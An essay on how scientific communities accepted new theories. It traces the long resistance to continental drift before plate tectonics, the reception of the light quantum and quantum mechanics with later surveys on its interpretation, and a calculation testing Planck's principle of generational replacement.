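Textbooks usually attribute the rejection to the lack of a believable cause for the movement. Wegener thought the continents ploughed through the ocean floor, and he suggested two forces that might drive them: a slight push away from the poles, caused by the Earth's rotation, and the pull of the tides. Critics replied that both were far too weak.

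Oreskes calls this explanation false, because other geologists soon proposed better mechanisms. Scandinavia has been rising since its ice sheet melted, which shows that the rock beneath it can flow, at least vertically. Reginald Daly at Harvard suggested that continents could slide downhill over a glassy layer under their own weight. The Irish geologist John Joly thought radioactive heat built up until the layer below the continents began to melt, and weak forces could then move the continents for a time.

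Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, came closest to the modern view. Around 1930 he argued that radioactive heat drives slow convection currents in the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust. In his model, hot rock rises under the mid-ocean ridges, spreads sideways and sinks at the ocean deeps, carrying the continents along. Geophysicists objected that earthquake waves pass through the mantle as they would through a rigid solid. Holmes answered that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a small force applied for millions of years. Pitch, for example, shatters under a hammer but spreads slowly if left alone. Many geologists read and cited Holmes, and some thought he had found the cause of drift, but American opposition did not weaken.

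Oreskes traces that opposition to commitments that American geologists had made before they heard of Wegener. One was to a particular model of isostasy. The British astronomer George Airy had proposed that mountains stand high because the crust beneath them is thicker, just as a taller iceberg reaches deeper into the water. John Pratt had proposed that the crust reaches the same depth everywhere and stands higher where its rock is less dense. If the crust and mantle have densities of 2.8 and 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre, Airy's model requires about 17 km of extra crust under a plateau 3 km high. In Pratt's model, the rock under the plateau would instead be about 3 per cent less dense, if the base of the crust lies at 100 km.

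John Hayford and William Bowie used Pratt's model to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States with great precision. Although their success supported isostasy in general, many Americans came to treat it as evidence for Pratt's model. Moving continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which didn't fit that model, so they kept the model and rejected drift.

They also had firm ideas about method. T. C. Chamberlin of the University of Chicago had taught them to consider several hypotheses at once and weigh each against the observations. Wegener argued for one large theory and gathered evidence for it, which American readers considered bad science and even somewhat autocratic. Finally, they relied on uniformitarianism, the principle of using the present to interpret the past. For instance, they inferred ancient climates from fossil animals. If moving continents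 had rearranged the world's climates, a continent in the tropics might not have had tropical animals, and these inferences could be wrong.

The American treatment of land bridges supports Oreskes. In 1933, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land like the isthmus of Panama had risen between the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain, yet the idea won wide acceptance. It also explained the fossils poorly. Works in Progress notes that animals able to survive every climate along such a bridge should also have spread into many climates within each continent. Geologists who accepted the idea can't have applied a strict standard of evidence to every theory.

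The uniformitarian part of her explanation is less convincing. The philosopher Michael Ruse (1981) argues in *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology?* that geologists judged theories by much the same methods before and after they accepted that continents move. The modern theory explains the past by processes that still operate, so geologists did not have to abandon uniformitarianism to accept it. American geologists in the 1920s may still have feared that they would have to.

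### What Wegener got wrong

Some of the objections to Wegener were good ones. In 1924 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys pointed out that Wegener had treated the ocean floor as soft, as rock might be at the high temperatures beneath a continent, but the ocean floor is close to 0°C. The floor also has hills and valleys as large as those on land, which would flatten out if the rock were so weak. Xavier Le Pichon, who helped build the theory that replaced Wegener's, considers this simple objection fatal to Wegener's model (*The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics in earth sciences*, 2013). Jeffreys worked in Britain, so American habits of thought can't explain his opposition.

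Wegener also believed he had direct proof of drift. Astronomical measurements seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe at about ten metres a year, but the measurements were inaccurate. Continents move at a few centimetres a year, hundreds of times more slowly. He also thought North America and Europe had finally separated in the Quaternary, the last 2.6 million years, but they separated tens of millions of years earlier. The two mistakes supported each other, because at ten metres a year Greenland could have travelled 1,500 km in 150,000 years. *The Discovery of Plate Tectonics* suggests that his errors about speeds and forces made other scientists take him less seriously.

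Geologists were therefore reasonable to reject Wegener's version of drift in 1925. By the mid-1930s they had less excuse for treating the question as closed, because Holmes's mechanism did not need continents to plough through anything. But nobody could yet observe the mantle's currents or measure a continent's movement, so Holmes had no decisive test to offer.

### Reactions in different parts of the world

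Americans were the most hostile to drift. The prevailing view at a 1926 symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists was strongly against it. In the published volume, R. T. Chamberlin complained that believers would have to "forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years". But journals did publish work on drift. The geologist Steven Dutch points out in *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* that a leading journal gave the American Frank Taylor 43 pages for his own version of drift in 1910.

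European geologists were more divided, and support was most common among geologists who worked in the southern hemisphere. Alexander du Toit of South Africa travelled to South America to compare its rock layers with those at home, and published the results in 1927. His 1937 book, *Our Wandering Continents*, had little effect in North America. Lumen Learning's *Developing the Theory* describes the continents' former connection as obvious to field geologists in the south, who could see the same fossil plants and reptiles on several continents.

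The historian Henry Frankel attributes the regional split to which rocks geologists knew. They had no standard way of taking field notes, so two geologists could visit the same site and return with very different descriptions. They tended to trust only their own observations and those of colleagues they knew. Works in Progress finds this plausible but says that Frankel does not specify which local problems drift solved. Dutch partly answers this by noting that few Americans did research in the southern hemisphere and that North America had been warm during the southern ice age, so drift solved a problem they did not have. Local experience and the prior commitments that Oreskes describes probably reinforced each other, since geologists who saw no problem in their local rocks had little reason to give up a model that worked.

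### Rock magnetism in the 1950s

The new evidence came first from British physicists who were studying the history of the Earth's magnetic field. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the field and keep that direction. A compass needle that can swing vertically lies flat at the equator and points straight down at the north magnetic pole. Averaged over thousands of years, its dip depends on latitude according to the formula

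tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude).

At London's latitude, the magnetic dip should be about 68°. A rock found there with a magnetic dip of 49° would have formed at a latitude of about 30°, unless the rock had tilted or the pole had moved.

Patrick Blackett's group in London concluded that England had turned 30° clockwise and moved north, and that India had moved 7,000 km north in 80 million years. Keith Runcorn's group thought that the pole had moved instead. They tested this by using rocks of different ages to plot where the pole seemed to have been, first for Europe and then for North America. If the pole alone had moved, the two tracks should have matched, but they differed consistently. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* explains that the difference disappeared if Europe and North America had once been joined, and Runcorn came to accept drift.

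Most geologists did not follow him at once. They knew little about rock magnetism, and the specialists disagreed. But Le Pichon recalls that at a 1964 symposium in London, almost all the British scientists accepted that continents had moved, mainly because of the magnetic results, while most of the Americans still did not.

### Hess, Dietz and the spreading sea floor

The American debate depended on evidence from the ocean floor. The US Navy wanted maps for submarine warfare and provided nearly 90 per cent of the money for academic oceanography in the 1950s. At the Lamont observatory in New York, Marie Tharp spent weeks drafting maps of the Atlantic floor from six years of depth soundings, as Diana Crow recounts in *Faultlines in geology*. In 1952 she identified a valley along the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. Researchers later found that the ridges form a connected system about 60,000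 km long and that earthquakes occur all along it. They also found surprisingly little sediment on the ocean floor. If the oceans were as old as the continents, billions of years of erosion should have left a very thick layer.

Tharp's colleague Bruce Heezen concluded that the Earth was expanding and that the oceans were opening at the ridges. Their director, Maurice Ewing, rightly thought this physically absurd, and explained the ridges by convection currents that stayed deep below the surface. In 1960, Harry Hess of Princeton proposed that the currents reach the surface. Mantle rock rises at the ridges, becomes new sea floor, moves outwards and sinks again at the ocean trenches. Robert Dietz named this process sea-floor spreading in 1961, and Hess's paper was published in 1962.

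Hess proposed that the ocean floor is young because the mantle keeps replacing it, and that the continents ride passively on the moving rock. In this model, Jeffreys's objection no longer applied. Hess was wrong about what the ocean crust is made of. He called his paper "an essay in geopoetry", and Le Pichon thinks Hess may have been cautious partly because senior American geophysicists were aggressive towards anyone who defended moving continents.

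### The magnetic stripes

Hess's theory could also explain a strange pattern that geophysicists had already mapped. In 1961, Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff published a survey of the Pacific floor off North America that showed long parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism. Other researchers had shown that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so that a compass needle would point south. In 1963, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, combined these reversals with Hess's theory. If new sea floor forms at a ridge while the field keeps reversing, the floor should record the reversals as stripes parallel to the ridge. Morley also saw that the stripes on one side of the ridge should mirror those on the other.

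A single stripe is enough to measure the speed of spreading. The field last reversed fully about 0.78 million years ago. If a ship finds the boundary from that reversal 20 km from the centre of a ridge, the floor on that side has moved

20 km ÷ 0.78 million years ≈ 26 km per million years, or about 2.6 cm a year.

If the other side moves equally fast, the two sides separate at about 5.1 cm a year.

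Any stripe would give some speed, so the test comes from using that speed to predict where other stripes should lie. The field also pointed in its present direction during a short interval between about 1.07 and 0.99 million years ago, now called the Jaramillo event. At the speed just calculated, a narrow stripe from that interval should lie between about 25 and 27 km from the centre, with a matching one on the opposite side. Every older reversal gives another pair of predictions, if the speed has stayed steady.

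Few people took notice at first. Two journals rejected Morley's paper, and one reviewer said it was better suited to a cocktail party than to publication. Le Pichon read Vine and Matthews's paper when it appeared but doesn't remember any serious debate about it at Lamont. The known stripes were not near a recognized ridge, and surveys of the known ridges showed irregular patterns. In 1965, Vine and the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson examined a ridge off western Canada and found good symmetry in its stripes. But the stripes did not match the accepted dates of the reversals very well, because those dates were still partly wrong.

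### Why scientists changed their minds in 1966

Le Pichon was then one of the sceptics. He had calculated how much heat should flow through the sea floor if Hess was right, and the result was three times what his colleagues had measured. He also expected the sinking sea floor to have crumpled the sediment in the trenches, but the sediment was undisturbed. He completed a thesis that rejected sea-floor spreading.

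Le Pichon returned to Lamont in May 1966 after several months away, and Walter Pitman showed him a new magnetic profile that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across a ridge in the South Pacific. The profile was about 1,000 km long and almost perfectly symmetrical. It matched the dates of magnetic reversals that Lamont's own researchers had found in sediment cores, and it included the Jaramillo event, which Richard Doell and Brent Dalrymple had just identified independently. Le Pichon went home, asked his wife for a drink and told her that his thesis was wrong and Hess was right.

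Earthquakes provided a separate test. In many places a fracture cuts across a ridge, and the ridge resumes some distance to one side. If movement along the fracture had torn one ridge in two, the two sides should still be sliding in the direction of the offset. But if both pieces of ridge are producing new seafloor, the rock between them must slide the opposite way. Wilson worked this out in 1965 and called such fractures transform faults. Lynn Sykes at Lamont studied the earthquakes along them and found that the rock moved as Wilson had predicted. At a conference in New York in November 1966, the chairman, Edward Bullard, could not find anyone willing to defend fixed continents.

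Historians disagree about how much of this change to credit to evidence. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, argues that evidence is always open to interpretation and that geologists read it through long-standing beliefs in a stable or a changing Earth. Two scientists' responses to the heat measurements fit his argument. Le Pichon assumed a mantle temperature of 1,500°C, found that Hess's theory predicted more heat than had been measured, and rejected it. A year later Dan McKenzie, who already believed in spreading, removed the same discrepancy by choosing 550°C. Le Pichon's temperature was the better one. The real explanation, which emerged only after 1969, was that seawater circulating through the crust carries away heat that the instruments did not measure.

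The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Validation of Continental Drift*, similarly held that new facts collected under an old theory rarely change anyone's mind. Mason and Raff's map, for example, did not change minds in 1961. But the *Eltanin* profile did so within weeks, even among people who had argued publicly or in print for the other side. Vine, Matthews and Morley had said beforehand what such a profile should look like, and people who assumed a stable Earth had no reason to expect that pattern. Geologists could explain away a heat measurement to fit their prior beliefs more easily than they could a thousand kilometres of matching stripes.

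### From spreading sea floor to plates

Sea-floor spreading described what happens at ridges, but it did not yet say how the whole surface moves. Jason Morgan of Princeton supplied the geometry in a talk in April 1967. He treated the outer Earth as a few rigid blocks, later called plates, and used Euler's theorem that any movement of a rigid piece across a sphere is a rotation about some axis. The speed at a given point is then

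speed = rate of rotation × Earth's radius × sin(θ),

where θ is the point's angular distance from the pole of the rotation. Two plates that separate at 4 cm a year at 90° from the pole must separate at only 2 cm a year at 30° from it. Measurements at different places along a ridge can therefore show whether plates are really rigid.

Few people in the audience followed Morgan, but Le Pichon read a draft of his paper, tested the idea on the world's ridges, and found that it worked. McKenzie and Robert Parker published the same principles in December 1967, three months before Morgan's own paper appeared. In June 1968, Le Pichon published a model of the whole Earth with six plates. He used spreading at the ridges to predict where plates should converge, and the predictions agreed well with the earthquakes at the trenches.

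Geologists accepted the theory they came to call plate tectonics before anyone had measured a plate moving. Drilling between 1968 and 1975 confirmed the predicted ages of the ocean floor, and satellites and radio telescopes measured the movements directly in the 1980s. Geologists also accepted the theory before anyone had explained the sediment in the trenches. As with Dalton's atoms, scientists adopted a theory that worked better overall and left some contrary evidence for later. Ruse, writing a decade after the change, still listed the ultimate cause of the movement as an open question, which also counts against the view that geologists had rejected drift only because they demanded a complete mechanism.

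### How long did acceptance take?

Counting from Wegener's first paper in 1912, the waiting phase lasted about 45 years among British geophysicists, who were taking drift seriously again by the late 1950s. Among American earth scientists it lasted 54 years, until 1966. Geologists had known about the theory long before then but had mostly rejected it. The spreading phase lasted less than ten years in Britain and about four in the United States, if Works in Progress is right that acceptance was almost total by 1970. According to Oreskes, the theory became the unifying framework of the earth sciences in the early 1970s.

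Other starting dates give very different totals. Pellegrini traces the idea to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and floods had torn America away from Europe and Africa. Ruse thinks that Hess did not really revive Wegener's theory, because Hess's continents did not plough through the sea floor. Measured from Hess in 1960, American acceptance took only six years. But 1912 seems the better date, because the claim that geologists had found so hard to accept was that continents had moved thousands of kilometres, and Wegener had already made a detailed case for it.

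These dates come mostly from participants and historians rather than from counts of opinion, and they fit marine geophysicists better than other geologists. In April 1967, five months after nobody in New York would defend fixed continents, Science News reported that geologists were split over whether the evidence amounted to proof (*50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*). Some sceptics gave way in stages. Dutch remembers them accepting plate tectonics for the last 200 million years, which the sea floor records, while denying that it applied earlier. Geologists now generally apply it to the last two billion years and are less sure about earlier periods.

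## How did physicists come to accept quantum mechanics?

Physicists worked out quantum mechanics, their theory of matter and light at the atomic scale, between 1925 and 1927, and specialists were soon using it routinely. Most physicists had taken about twenty years to accept an earlier step, Albert Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy. Physicists have never agreed on what quantum mechanics describes, whereas geologists who accepted plate tectonics agreed that it describes rigid plates moving across the Earth.

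### Einstein's light quantum

Around 1900, nearly all physicists thought that light was a wave. Their best evidence was interference. Where two beams overlap, some places are darker than they would be under one beam alone. Waves can do this because a crest and a trough cancel, but a second stream of particles should only add light.

Einstein accepted this evidence, but he pointed out that optical experiments measure averages over time. He suggested that the energy of light is nevertheless concentrated in indivisible packets, which he called light quanta and physicists now call photons. The energy of each packet is

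E = hν,

where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant that Max Planck had introduced in 1900 in his theory of the radiation from hot bodies. Planck had divided energy into portions only as a mathematical device. Kuhn argued this in 1978, and historians now generally accept it, as Brush (2007), in *How ideas became knowledge*, reports.

Light can knock electrons out of a metal, and Einstein used his packets to explain how. Each electron absorbs one quantum and uses up a certain amount of energy, W, in escaping. The fastest electrons should therefore leave with an energy of

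hν − W.

Suppose W is 2.3 electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy suited to atoms). Violet light with quanta of 3.1 eV ejects electrons with energies of up to 0.8 eV. Red light with quanta of 1.8 eV ejects none, no matter how bright it is.

The American physicist Robert Millikan confirmed this equation in 1916 with the best measurements anyone had made. In the same paper, he called the theory behind it "wholly untenable". Almost all physicists of the time shared his view, according to *Einstein's Revolutionary Light–Quantum Hypothesis* (Stuewer, 2006). A draft citation for Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize mentioned his theory of the photoelectric effect, but the electors changed it to credit him only with the law.

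The sceptics could accept the equation because they could interpret it another way. Max Laue wrote to Einstein in 1906 that radiation behaves as if it consisted of quanta only when it exchanges energy with matter. Planck took a similar view. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, electrons absorbed and emitted fixed amounts of energy, but Bohr still thought light travelled as a wave.

Experiments also seemed to count against light quanta. In 1909 the British physicist G. I. Taylor photographed diffraction patterns, which also depend on interference, in light so faint that some exposures lasted three months. If the patterns came from many packets acting together, they should have blurred when few packets were present, but they stayed sharp. In 1920 Albert Michelson measured the width of a star by combining light from two mirrors 20 feet apart. Hendrik Lorentz objected that a quantum would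 have to be 20 feet long to reach both mirrors, yet small enough for a single electron to capture. Brush seems right to consider Millikan's position reasonable. Light quanta had one confirmed equation in their favour, but other hypotheses could also explain it, and light quanta could not account for interference.

### Compton's experiment

Arthur Compton, at Washington University in St Louis, tried several other explanations of his X-ray results before he turned to light quanta. He directed X-rays at graphite and found that the scattered rays had a longer wavelength than the original ones. According to the wave theory, a wave shakes an electron at the wave's own frequency and the electron emits waves at that same frequency, so scattering from a stationary electron should not have changed the wavelength. The wavelength could increase if the electrons were already moving away from the source,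 but at the wavelength Compton used, they would all have had to move at about 3 per cent of the speed of light, and nothing in the wave theory explained why they would move that fast.

In *A Quantum Theory of the Scattering of X-rays by Light Elements* (1923), Compton treated the process as a collision between two particles. A quantum of wavelength λ has momentum h/λ. Suppose it hits an electron of mass m at rest and leaves at 90° with a new wavelength λ′. The electron has to take up the difference between the two momenta, and since these are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives its momentum p:

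p² = (h/λ)² + (h/λ′)².

The total energy must also stay the same. If c is the speed of light,

hc/λ + mc² = hc/λ′ + √(p²c² + m²c⁴).

Substituting the first equation into the second makes most of the terms cancel, and the result is

λ′ − λ = h/(mc) = 2.43 picometres,

a picometre being a trillionth of a metre. For any other angle θ, the increase is this number times (1 − cos θ).

Compton's X-rays had a wavelength of 70.8 picometres, and his formula gives about 73.2 for rays scattered at 90°. He measured 73.0. A quantum scattered at that angle starts with about 17,500 electronvolts and transfers about 580 to the electron. Compton could not have changed the formula to fit his data, because it has no adjustable constants. It also implies that electrons recoil from these collisions, which nobody had yet observed with ordinary X-rays. Within two months, C. T. R. Wilson reported seeing the tracks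 of recoiling electrons.

Bohr still wanted to keep light a pure wave. In 1924 he, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy and momentum are conserved only on average over many collisions, not in each one. They were prepared to give up one of the best-established laws in physics to avoid treating light as particles. In 1925 two groups, one of them Compton's, tested individual collisions and found that energy and momentum were conserved in each one. Bohr conceded in print but continued to express doubts in private letters.

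To measure how far opinion moved, Brush read more than 250 books and articles published from 1916 to 1935. The table shows how many of them favoured some kind of particle theory alongside the wave theory.

| Years | Monographs and technical reviews | Textbooks and popular articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1916–20 | 5 of 14 (36%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| 1921–25 | 21 of 37 (57%) | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| 1926–30 | 26 of 31 (84%) | 45 of 64 (70%) |
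| 1931–35 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 46 of 55 (84%) |

The change began before Compton's paper, since nine of the 20 monographs from 1921 and 1922 already favoured particles. Brush also lists 28 scientists who supported a particle theory before 1923 and 18 who opposed one, with one man on both lists because he changed his mind. Both groups had a median age of about 40 in 1920. But some of the supporters preferred J. J. Thomson's vaguer particle theory to Einstein's, so historians who say that most physicists rejected Einstein's version may still be right. Brush's sample is not random, because he read what was easily available in American libraries.

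On these figures, the waiting phase for the light quantum lasted about 15 years and the spreading phase about ten. Brush doubts that either the photoelectric effect or Compton's result alone would have been enough to persuade physicists. He also found no author who argued that Compton's theory deserved extra credit because Compton had predicted the recoil electrons before anyone saw them.

### Matrices and waves

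Physicists in the early 1920s still had no consistent theory of the atom. In Bohr's model, electrons circled the nucleus only on certain orbits and jumped between them. The model gave the right colours for the light hydrogen emits but failed for helium, and Bohr could not explain why only those orbits were permitted.

In July 1925 Werner Heisenberg dropped the orbits, which nobody could observe. He worked instead with tables of numbers that described jumps between pairs of states and could be compared with the light that atoms emit. Max Born, his professor at Göttingen, recognized that Heisenberg was multiplying these tables by the mathematicians' rule for matrices. With matrices, the order of multiplication matters. If p stands for momentum and q for position, the central rule of the new theory was

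pq − qp = h/(2πi),

where i is the square root of −1. For ordinary numbers the left side would be zero. Born and Pascual Jordan sent off a fuller version in September, and Paul Dirac in Cambridge reached similar results independently by November, as the dates in *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* (2010) show. Wolfgang Pauli then managed to calculate the energy levels of hydrogen with matrices.

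Erwin Schrödinger took a different route in January 1926. Louis de Broglie had suggested in 1924 that electrons have a wavelength too, equal to h divided by their momentum, and Schrödinger found an equation for such waves. The simplest case is an electron shut between two walls a distance L apart. The wave has to vanish at the walls, so a whole number n of half-wavelengths must fit between them, just as on a guitar string. The wavelength is then 2L/n, the momentum is nh/(2L), and the energy is

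E = p²/(2m) = n²h²/(8mL²).

If the walls are one nanometre apart, the electron can have an energy of 0.38, 1.50 or 3.38 electronvolts, and so on, but nothing in between. Bohr had assumed that energy levels were separate, and this now followed from the requirement that the wave fit between the walls.

Physicists thus had two theories that gave the same results but seemed to have nothing in common, which baffled them, according to *Chasing Individuation* (2016). Later in 1926 Schrödinger showed how to translate between the two. In his theory, momentum corresponds to an operation on the wave ψ: differentiate it with respect to position and multiply by h/(2πi). The product rule of calculus then gives

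p(qψ) − q(pψ) = (h/2πi)ψ,

which is the matrix rule again. He could also calculate the numbers in Heisenberg's tables from his own waves. Physicists and mathematicians took until about 1932 to build a single framework that covered both theories.

Physicists were still unclear about what the wave was. In the summer of 1926, Born proposed that the square of its height at each place gives the probability of finding the particle there. An electron in the lowest energy level between the two walls, for example, has a 61 per cent chance of being found in the middle third. Joas (2025), in *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics*, quotes the historian Mara Beller's view that Born was trying to solve a problem about colliding particles, not to settle what the theory meant.

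### Why working use spread so quickly

Most physicists had never needed matrices, but they had used wave equations for a century to study strings, sound and light. Friedrich Hund, who took part in these events and later wrote their history, said Schrödinger's equation suited the mathematics physicists already knew. He thought this, together with Born's probability interpretation, led to a great many applications around 1927. Felix Klein had similarly helped non-Euclidean geometry gain acceptance by connecting it with a geometry mathematicians already practised.

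Familiar mathematics could also mislead physicists. An electron between walls has a wave much like a string's, but the wave for two electrons depends on six coordinates, three for each particle, so it is not a wave in ordinary space. *Introduction to Volume 15 of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* (2018) describes how Einstein saw this problem at once. He still preferred Schrödinger's theory to the matrix papers, about which he wrote, "my instinct still balks at this kind of conception".

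Publication was also quick. According to *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* (2022), journals could print a paper within two or three months, and another author might cite it in a new manuscript a month later. Physicists also wrote to one another constantly and moved between Göttingen, Copenhagen and Munich. Lobachevsky, in Kazan, had no comparable way to exchange ideas with other mathematicians.

By October 1927 Born and Heisenberg were calling quantum mechanics a "closed theory" whose basic assumptions would not change. Joas thinks historians have taken this too literally. Many physicists expected another upheaval and applied the theory partly to find out where it would break, and in doing so they came to understand it better. In January 1925, for instance, Pauli had proposed that no two electrons in an atom can share the same state, but he could not say why. Dirac connected this with the new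 theory in August 1926 by assuming that the wave for two electrons changes sign when they swap places. If both electrons are in the same state, swapping them changes nothing, so the wave must equal its own negative. It is then zero everywhere, which means the two electrons cannot share that state.

The historian Paul Forman argued in 1971 that part of the change had a cultural cause. German physicists worked among intellectuals who despised mechanical cause and effect after the defeat of 1918, and he thought this made the physicists more willing to give up strict causality. The intellectual climate may have affected how some of them spoke about the theory, but it cannot explain why Dirac used it in Cambridge. Einstein also lived in Berlin throughout those years without giving up causality.

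The waiting phase for quantum mechanics lasted only months, and the spreading phase among specialists lasted two or three years. These estimates rest on the accounts of participants and historians, not on a survey of books like the one Brush did. They also leave out the two decades before 1925, when physicists were learning that classical mechanics failed for atoms. By 1925 many were already looking for a replacement.

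### Founders who disputed the theory's meaning

Young physicists did much of this work. *One Hundred Years of Quantum Physics* notes that Dirac and Jordan were 23 in 1925, and concludes that the new theory needed a new generation. But Schrödinger was 38 when he published the equation that most physicists used, and Born, who proposed its standard interpretation, was 43.

| Physicist | Age reached in 1925 | Main contribution | Later position |
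|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 46 | Light quantum | Thought quantum mechanics incomplete |
| Born | 43 | Matrix mechanics, probabilities | Regarded chance as fundamental |
| Bohr | 40 | Model of the atom | Led the Copenhagen view |
| Schrödinger | 38 | Wave equation | Kept his doubts about the Copenhagen view |
| de Broglie | 33 | Waves of matter | Proposed a rival account in 1927, dropped it and later returned to it |
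| Pauli | 25 | Exclusion rule, hydrogen by matrices | Defended the Copenhagen view |
| Heisenberg | 24 | First matrix theory | Defended the Copenhagen view and gave it its name |

The critics accepted the theory's predictions but rejected the claim that it was a complete description of nature. They understood the mathematics, some of which they had invented. The two sides also did not divide clearly by age, since Schrödinger and de Broglie, both critics, were younger than Bohr, who defended the theory.

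Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen made the best-known argument that quantum mechanics is incomplete in 1935. Quantum mechanics allows two particles to be linked so that measuring one's position reveals the other's position, and measuring one's momentum reveals the other's momentum. If measuring one particle cannot disturb the other when they are far apart, the other must have had both a position and a momentum all along. A wave function never specifies both exactly, so they concluded that it leaves something out.

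### The main interpretations

Most of the dispute concerns measurement. In Schrödinger's equation, a wave function changes smoothly and can spread over many places at once, but a detector finds the particle in only one place. The detector is made of atoms, so the equation should apply to it too, but it then gives a combination of all the possible readings. Schrödinger illustrated the problem with an imaginary cat that lives or dies depending on whether an atom decays. Until someone looks, the equation describes a combination of a live cat and a dead one.

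*What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 survey in which the journal *Nature* asked physicists which solution they preferred. *Nature* staff emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published work involving quantum mechanics, also invited people at a centenary meeting, and received 1,101 responses.

| Interpretation | Account of measurement | Share |
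|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A particle has no definite properties until someone measures it. The observer and the equipment belong to the classical world, and the theory does not explain how one result comes about. | 36% |
| Epistemic | The wave function represents information about likely results, not the particle itself. Its sudden change is only a change in what someone knows. | 17% |
| Many worlds (Hugh Everett, 1957) | The wave function is real and never collapses. Every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe. | 15% |
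| Pilot wave (de Broglie, 1927; David Bohm, 1952) | Particles always have definite positions, and a real wave guides them. Its influence can be instantaneous over any distance. | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse (1980s) | A modified equation makes wave functions collapse by themselves, and a particle that interacts with a large detector almost at once. | 4% |

The other respondents chose rarer views, wrote in their own, or had none. Only 24 per cent of all respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct. Respondents split evenly, at 45 per cent each, on whether there is a boundary between the quantum and classical worlds. Even people who use the same label often mean different things by it. Among those who chose Copenhagen, 29 per cent thought the wave function represents something real, and 63 per cent thought it is only information about results.

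About 7 per cent of the people contacted replied, and those who care about interpretation were probably more likely to reply. But earlier polls also found no consensus. *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger, 2013) reports a poll of 33 participants at a 2011 conference, where 42 per cent chose Copenhagen, 18 per cent many worlds and none pilot waves. *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Norsen and Nelson, 2013) reports answers to the same questions at a conference whose organizers had invited mostly critics of Copenhagen. *Has Anything Changed?* (Jedlička, Kos and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of that second poll as 63 per cent for pilot waves and 4 per cent for Copenhagen. Small conference polls therefore mainly reflect who was invited, so a shift from 42 to 36 per cent is no evidence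 that Copenhagen has declined.

CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke down the Nature results by career stage and found a variety of views in every generation. The disagreement therefore does not seem to be between old and young, and retirements seem unlikely to end it.

### Use without a shared understanding

Physicists therefore accepted and used quantum mechanics quickly, but after a century they still do not agree on how to interpret it. This can be seen as a philosophical dispute rather than a failure to understand the theory. In the 2011 poll, 58 per cent of respondents said that personal philosophical prejudice plays a large role in the choice of interpretation. The interpretations broadly predict the same results, so two physicists who disagree about many worlds will still design the same transistor. Physicists also do well on the ordinary tests of understanding.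 They can explain why atoms emit particular colours, extend the theory to new materials and say where it fails, since it does not describe gravity.

The reply is largely right, but part of the dispute is about physics. Spontaneous-collapse theories change the equation, so experiments could in principle confirm them or rule them out. In the 1960s John Bell showed that if particles have definite properties before measurement and nothing distant can influence them, the results of certain measurements on linked pairs must stay within limits that quantum mechanics predicts they will exceed. Experimenters later found that the results do exceed those limits. This ruled out the most natural way of completing the theory as Einstein had wanted, and physicists learned it by pursuing a question that many of their colleagues considered idle.

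Physicists still disagree about what Bell's result means. In the Nature survey, 39 per cent said that measuring one particle of a linked pair instantly influences the other. Renato Renner, a physicist in Zurich, said he was puzzled by this, because a physical influence faster than light would contradict relativity. Some respondents may have meant only that the measurement instantly changes what we know about the other particle. Renner thinks that many researchers use quantum theory without engaging deeply with its meaning, but he doesn't blame them, because a field full of people like him would never have built a quantum computer. Schlosshauer and colleagues, however, credit research on the theory's foundations with giving rise to quantum information science, which includes quantum computing.

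## Did established experts change their minds, or were they replaced?

Planck's principle is that a new truth wins because the people who reject it "eventually die, and a new generation grows up" knowing it, not because it persuades them. Kuhn quoted it when he discussed resistance to new frameworks. If Planck was right, communities change their views by replacement, as newcomers with the new view succeed people with the old one. The alternative is conversion, in which existing members change their minds.

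Replacement is slow, and we can calculate roughly how slow. Suppose that 3 per cent of a field's members retire or die each year and newcomers take their places. After n years, the newcomers' share of the field is

1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which is 14 per cent after five years and 70 per cent after forty. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the members accept a new theory at the start. Replacement has its greatest possible effect if everyone who leaves is an opponent and everyone who arrives is a supporter. The last column of the table gives the acceptance that the theory could then reach if no opponent ever changed his mind.

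| Years | Newcomers' share of the field | Highest possible acceptance without conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 24% |
| 10 | 26% | 36% |
| 20 | 46% | 56% |
| 40 | 70% | 80% |

Geologists changed much faster than this. The physicist James Trefil wrote in 2003 that they gave up the fixed Earth in less than five years. If acceptance rose from 10 to 80 per cent in five years, replacement could account for at most 14 of those 70 percentage points. Opponents who stayed would have made up 76 per cent of the field, and nearly three quarters of them, or 56 per cent of the field, would have had to change their minds.

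The figures of 10 and 80 per cent are illustrative, and growth in the field would raise the limit. If the field also grew by 5 per cent a year, newcomers would make up a third of it after five years, and acceptance could reach about 41 per cent without any conversions. Even then, two-thirds of the remaining opponents would have to change their minds for acceptance to reach 80 per cent.

A change that takes forty years could happen because experts change their minds or because they are replaced, so its length does not show which occurred. Replacement can also happen without any change of view. If American geologists left the profession at a rate of 3 per cent a year, 70 per cent of those active at the time of the hostile 1926 symposium on continental drift would have left by 1966. Most of their successors had also rejected drift, because they had learned geology from people who rejected it.

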